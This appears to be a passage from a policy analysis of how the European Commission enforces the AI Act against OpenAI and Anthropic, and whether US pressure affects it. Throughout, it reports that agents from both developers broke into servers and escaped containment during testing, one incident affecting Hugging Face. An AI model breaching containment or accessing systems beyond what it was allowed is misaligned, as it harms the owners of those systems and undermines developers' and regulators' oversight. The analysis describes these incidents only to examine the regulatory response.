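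The courts reinforce this tendency because they mostly protect companies from too much enforcement. The Court of Justice can raise a fine as well as cut it, but a developer that gets a surprisingly low fine has no reason to appeal, so the court would probably never see the case. Claimants can also sue an EU institution for failing to act, but they must show that it had a duty to do so. That is hard when the law provides only that the Commission "may" open proceedings.

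Delay is the easiest of these to arrange. Officials can ask for another round of documents, grant a company's reasoned request for more time or wait for another legal opinion. In September 2025, the trade commissioner's concerns held up the Google decision for several days, although the Commission still imposed the fine. A delay of a few days does little harm, but in an AI case, a year's delay could mean that the model has left the market and several more capable ones have replaced it.

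A narrow scope is harder to attribute to American pressure, because Europeans themselves disagree about what the AI Office should investigate. In *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (Bertuzzi, 2026), Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, hopes that the office will not spend its limited capacity on "niche concerns". Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns against devoting all of it to cyberattacks and loss of control, and wants attention to fundamental rights too. If an investigation ignored discrimination by an American model, the reason might be American pressure, but it might equally be that one side had won this European argument.

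A settlement is also ambiguous evidence of political pressure, because binding commitments can make a model safer sooner than a fine that the company fights in court for years. The commitments need to fix the problem the AI Office found. If the office's testers concluded that a developer needed outside checks and the Commission accepted an internal review, the settlement would look like a concession to political pressure. Outsiders could judge this only if the Commission published both the findings and the commitments in enough detail to compare them.

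Pressure can also make enforcement firmer. A commissioner who intended to accept modest commitments would find them harder to defend after an American president publicly demanded that the case be dropped. Governments that are indifferent to AI documentation may care a good deal about who makes European law. Virkkunen's language had become firmer by October, when she said in an interview that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, as reported in Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

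If the Commission hardens its position in response to US pressure, it might open a weak case to prove its independence. Political pressure could therefore distort enforcement even when the Commission resists it.

### The record since August 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about the break-ins by their agents before the public knew. In a 31 July story carried by Euronext, an official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally". The Commission gained the powers to do so two days later.

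Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives 1 September. The later date cannot be right for the first requests, because Euractiv published an interview with Virkkunen about them on 26 August, and MLex reported them the same day. The AI Office therefore used its new powers about three weeks after gaining them, during the Brussels summer break.

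Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Virkkunen told Euractiv that this figure referred to questions about copyright, and far from all of the recipients were asked about security. Saying that the Commission questioned 30 companies about dangerous capabilities would therefore exaggerate the effort.

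The security questions covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice and how they monitor a model after release. According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the scientific panel in October that the questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

The Commission used a mild form of request for these first letters. Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information", and according to Euractiv, a company that does not answer can expect another request before it risks a fine. This gave the recipients some extra time. The form was also conventional, since the Commission uses simple requests in competition cases too, and it applied to companies from every region.

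For weeks the Commission did not name any recipient of its binding requests. In the interview that Inside IT reported on 12 October, Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic, and added that several Chinese companies had also received requests. That weakens the suspicion that the AI Office was pursuing only American developers, though she did not name the Chinese companies or say what the office had asked them.

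Meanwhile, the break-ins had become the main subject. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss loss of control, AI systems that improve themselves and the difficulty of monitoring new models. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, the experts warned that leading developers had inadequate cybersecurity and safety practices and that many incidents might go unreported. By then the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal questions about the incidents.

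The European Commission questioned the two companies again in November. Its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that the panel contributed questions and that the companies had to report every instance of a model breaching containment. The investigation had begun with two known incidents and now covered any others the companies had not made public. The Commission also asked what the companies had changed since. There is no public sign that the panel has issued a formal alert about either company.

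On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. Stanciuc said the Commission was still assessing the answers. By 6 December, it had not announced any evaluation under the Act, binding commitments, requested measures or fines involving any provider of a general-purpose model.

The US government has put little visible pressure on these cases, perhaps because American authorities were asking similar questions. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents on 14 October, the same day Virkkunen described the AI Office's requests in a speech in Dublin. An administration investigating the same companies would have trouble presenting the European questions as harassment. The autumn's cases are therefore weak evidence of how the Commission would act if Trump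 threatened a tariff over a specific AI case.

### Whether the Act covers a model under test

The Commission's best legal reason to hesitate is that the break-ins happened during testing. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers still use only for research or prototyping. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He considered it a stretch to argue that an agent's escape counts as the developer putting it into service.

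An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different reading. The official said the AI Office would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a good argument for having such a rule, but a weaker argument that the Act already contains it. A company places a model on the market by supplying it to others for distribution or use, and an agent that breaks into a server has not been supplied to anyone. The exclusion also has no clause ending it once a test causes harm outside the laboratory. It has an exception for testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that term for planned trials of a system for its intended purpose, so the exception is unlikely to cover an accident.

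A better argument for the Commission is that Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, and the word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's case is strongest if the company already sells the model, or releases it later without addressing what the test revealed. The exclusion covers only activity before release, so it would not excuse a poor assessment of a model that European customers are using.

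OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents in July, before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August. Their duties already applied, but a court might also object to a fine for conduct that ended before that date. This objection would not apply to a failure that continued into August or to a misleading answer to one of the autumn requests. The question about what the companies have changed since the incidents may therefore be useful legally as well as technically.

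Uncertainty about the exclusion also predates the dispute with Washington. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warned academics that publishing their models and code on platforms such as GitHub or Hugging Face could bring them under the Act, despite its promise not to interfere with science. These doubts are real, so a Commission lawyer could advise caution without considering tariffs.

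Legal caution and political caution should still lead the Commission to act differently. If it worried only about losing in court, it would drop the weak theory and keep the strong ones, concentrating on released models, security duties and conduct after 2 August. It would treat testing by Mistral or Alibaba the same way. If it worried about Washington, it would be tempted to use the exclusion to justify dropping the whole matter, including the parts the exclusion does not cover.

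### Signs of yielding, and how the record compares

No single sign would prove that the Commission had given in to pressure, because each has an innocent explanation. Several signs together, in a case where the law was clear, would be hard to explain any other way.

| Sign | Innocent explanation to rule out | Record to 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A planned step slips soon after an American threat, with no new questions to the company | Late or incomplete answers | No such delay known; opening of proceedings may slip to January |
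| The questions become narrower over time | The law does not cover the rest | They became broader in November |
| An American company gets gentler treatment than a European or Chinese one with the same fault | Better cooperation | Companies from several regions questioned; outcomes unknown |
| The AI Office needs deep access to a model but asks only for the public interface | Too few qualified staff | No evaluation known |
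| Commitments fall short of what the office's own testers wanted | A quicker remedy | No commitments known |
| A fine is far below those for similar breaches, with thin reasons | Prompt correction by the company | No fines yet |
| Commissioners overrule a recommendation from AI Office staff | Doubts in the legal service | Nothing public |

The AI Office's early steps are more consistent with ordinary caution than with yielding to US pressure. It sent its first requests soon after it got its powers, rejected voluntary documents as inadequate and then asked for more. But these steps carried little risk, and a Commission that meant to avoid fines altogether could have taken them too.

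The Commission's case against X under the Digital Services Act gives some idea of its normal pace. It sent X a request for information in October 2023 and opened proceedings a little over two months later, in December, more than a year before Trump returned to office. It fined X almost two years after that. If the Commission opened AI Act proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027, after questions sent in October, its pace would be about the same, in a less settled field of law. A decision against OpenAI or Anthropic in late 2028 would therefore not be slow by the Commission's standards, although it would be very slow compared with the pace of AI development.

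Four months after the Commission's powers began, its AI Office was not publicly known to have demanded access to any model for an evaluation. It could have done so to investigate systemic risk without waiting for the companies' answers. In spring 2026, during the dispute over access to Anthropic's Mythos, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had promised that once its powers began, the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to the model, IAPP reports. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that access would become mandatory where necessary, according to Agence Europe.

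The AI Office's shortage of safety staff is a plausible reason for not evaluating a leading model, although Mätzler notes that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Outside experts could also help. The Commission may appoint members of the scientific panel without a call for applications, provided they are independent of the developer. If the office had more staff and a panel of experts but still had not evaluated a leading model by the summer of 2027, understaffing would be a much less convincing explanation.

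The decision on formal proceedings will be an earlier test. The proposed American tariffs are open for comment until 5 January 2027, which gives the Commission a reason to prefer a later announcement even if nobody in Washington has asked for one. A delay into January would be almost no evidence that pressure had affected the decision. A delay into the spring would be stronger evidence if the companies had answered every question and the Commission had neither asked for more information nor explained its view of the testing exclusion.
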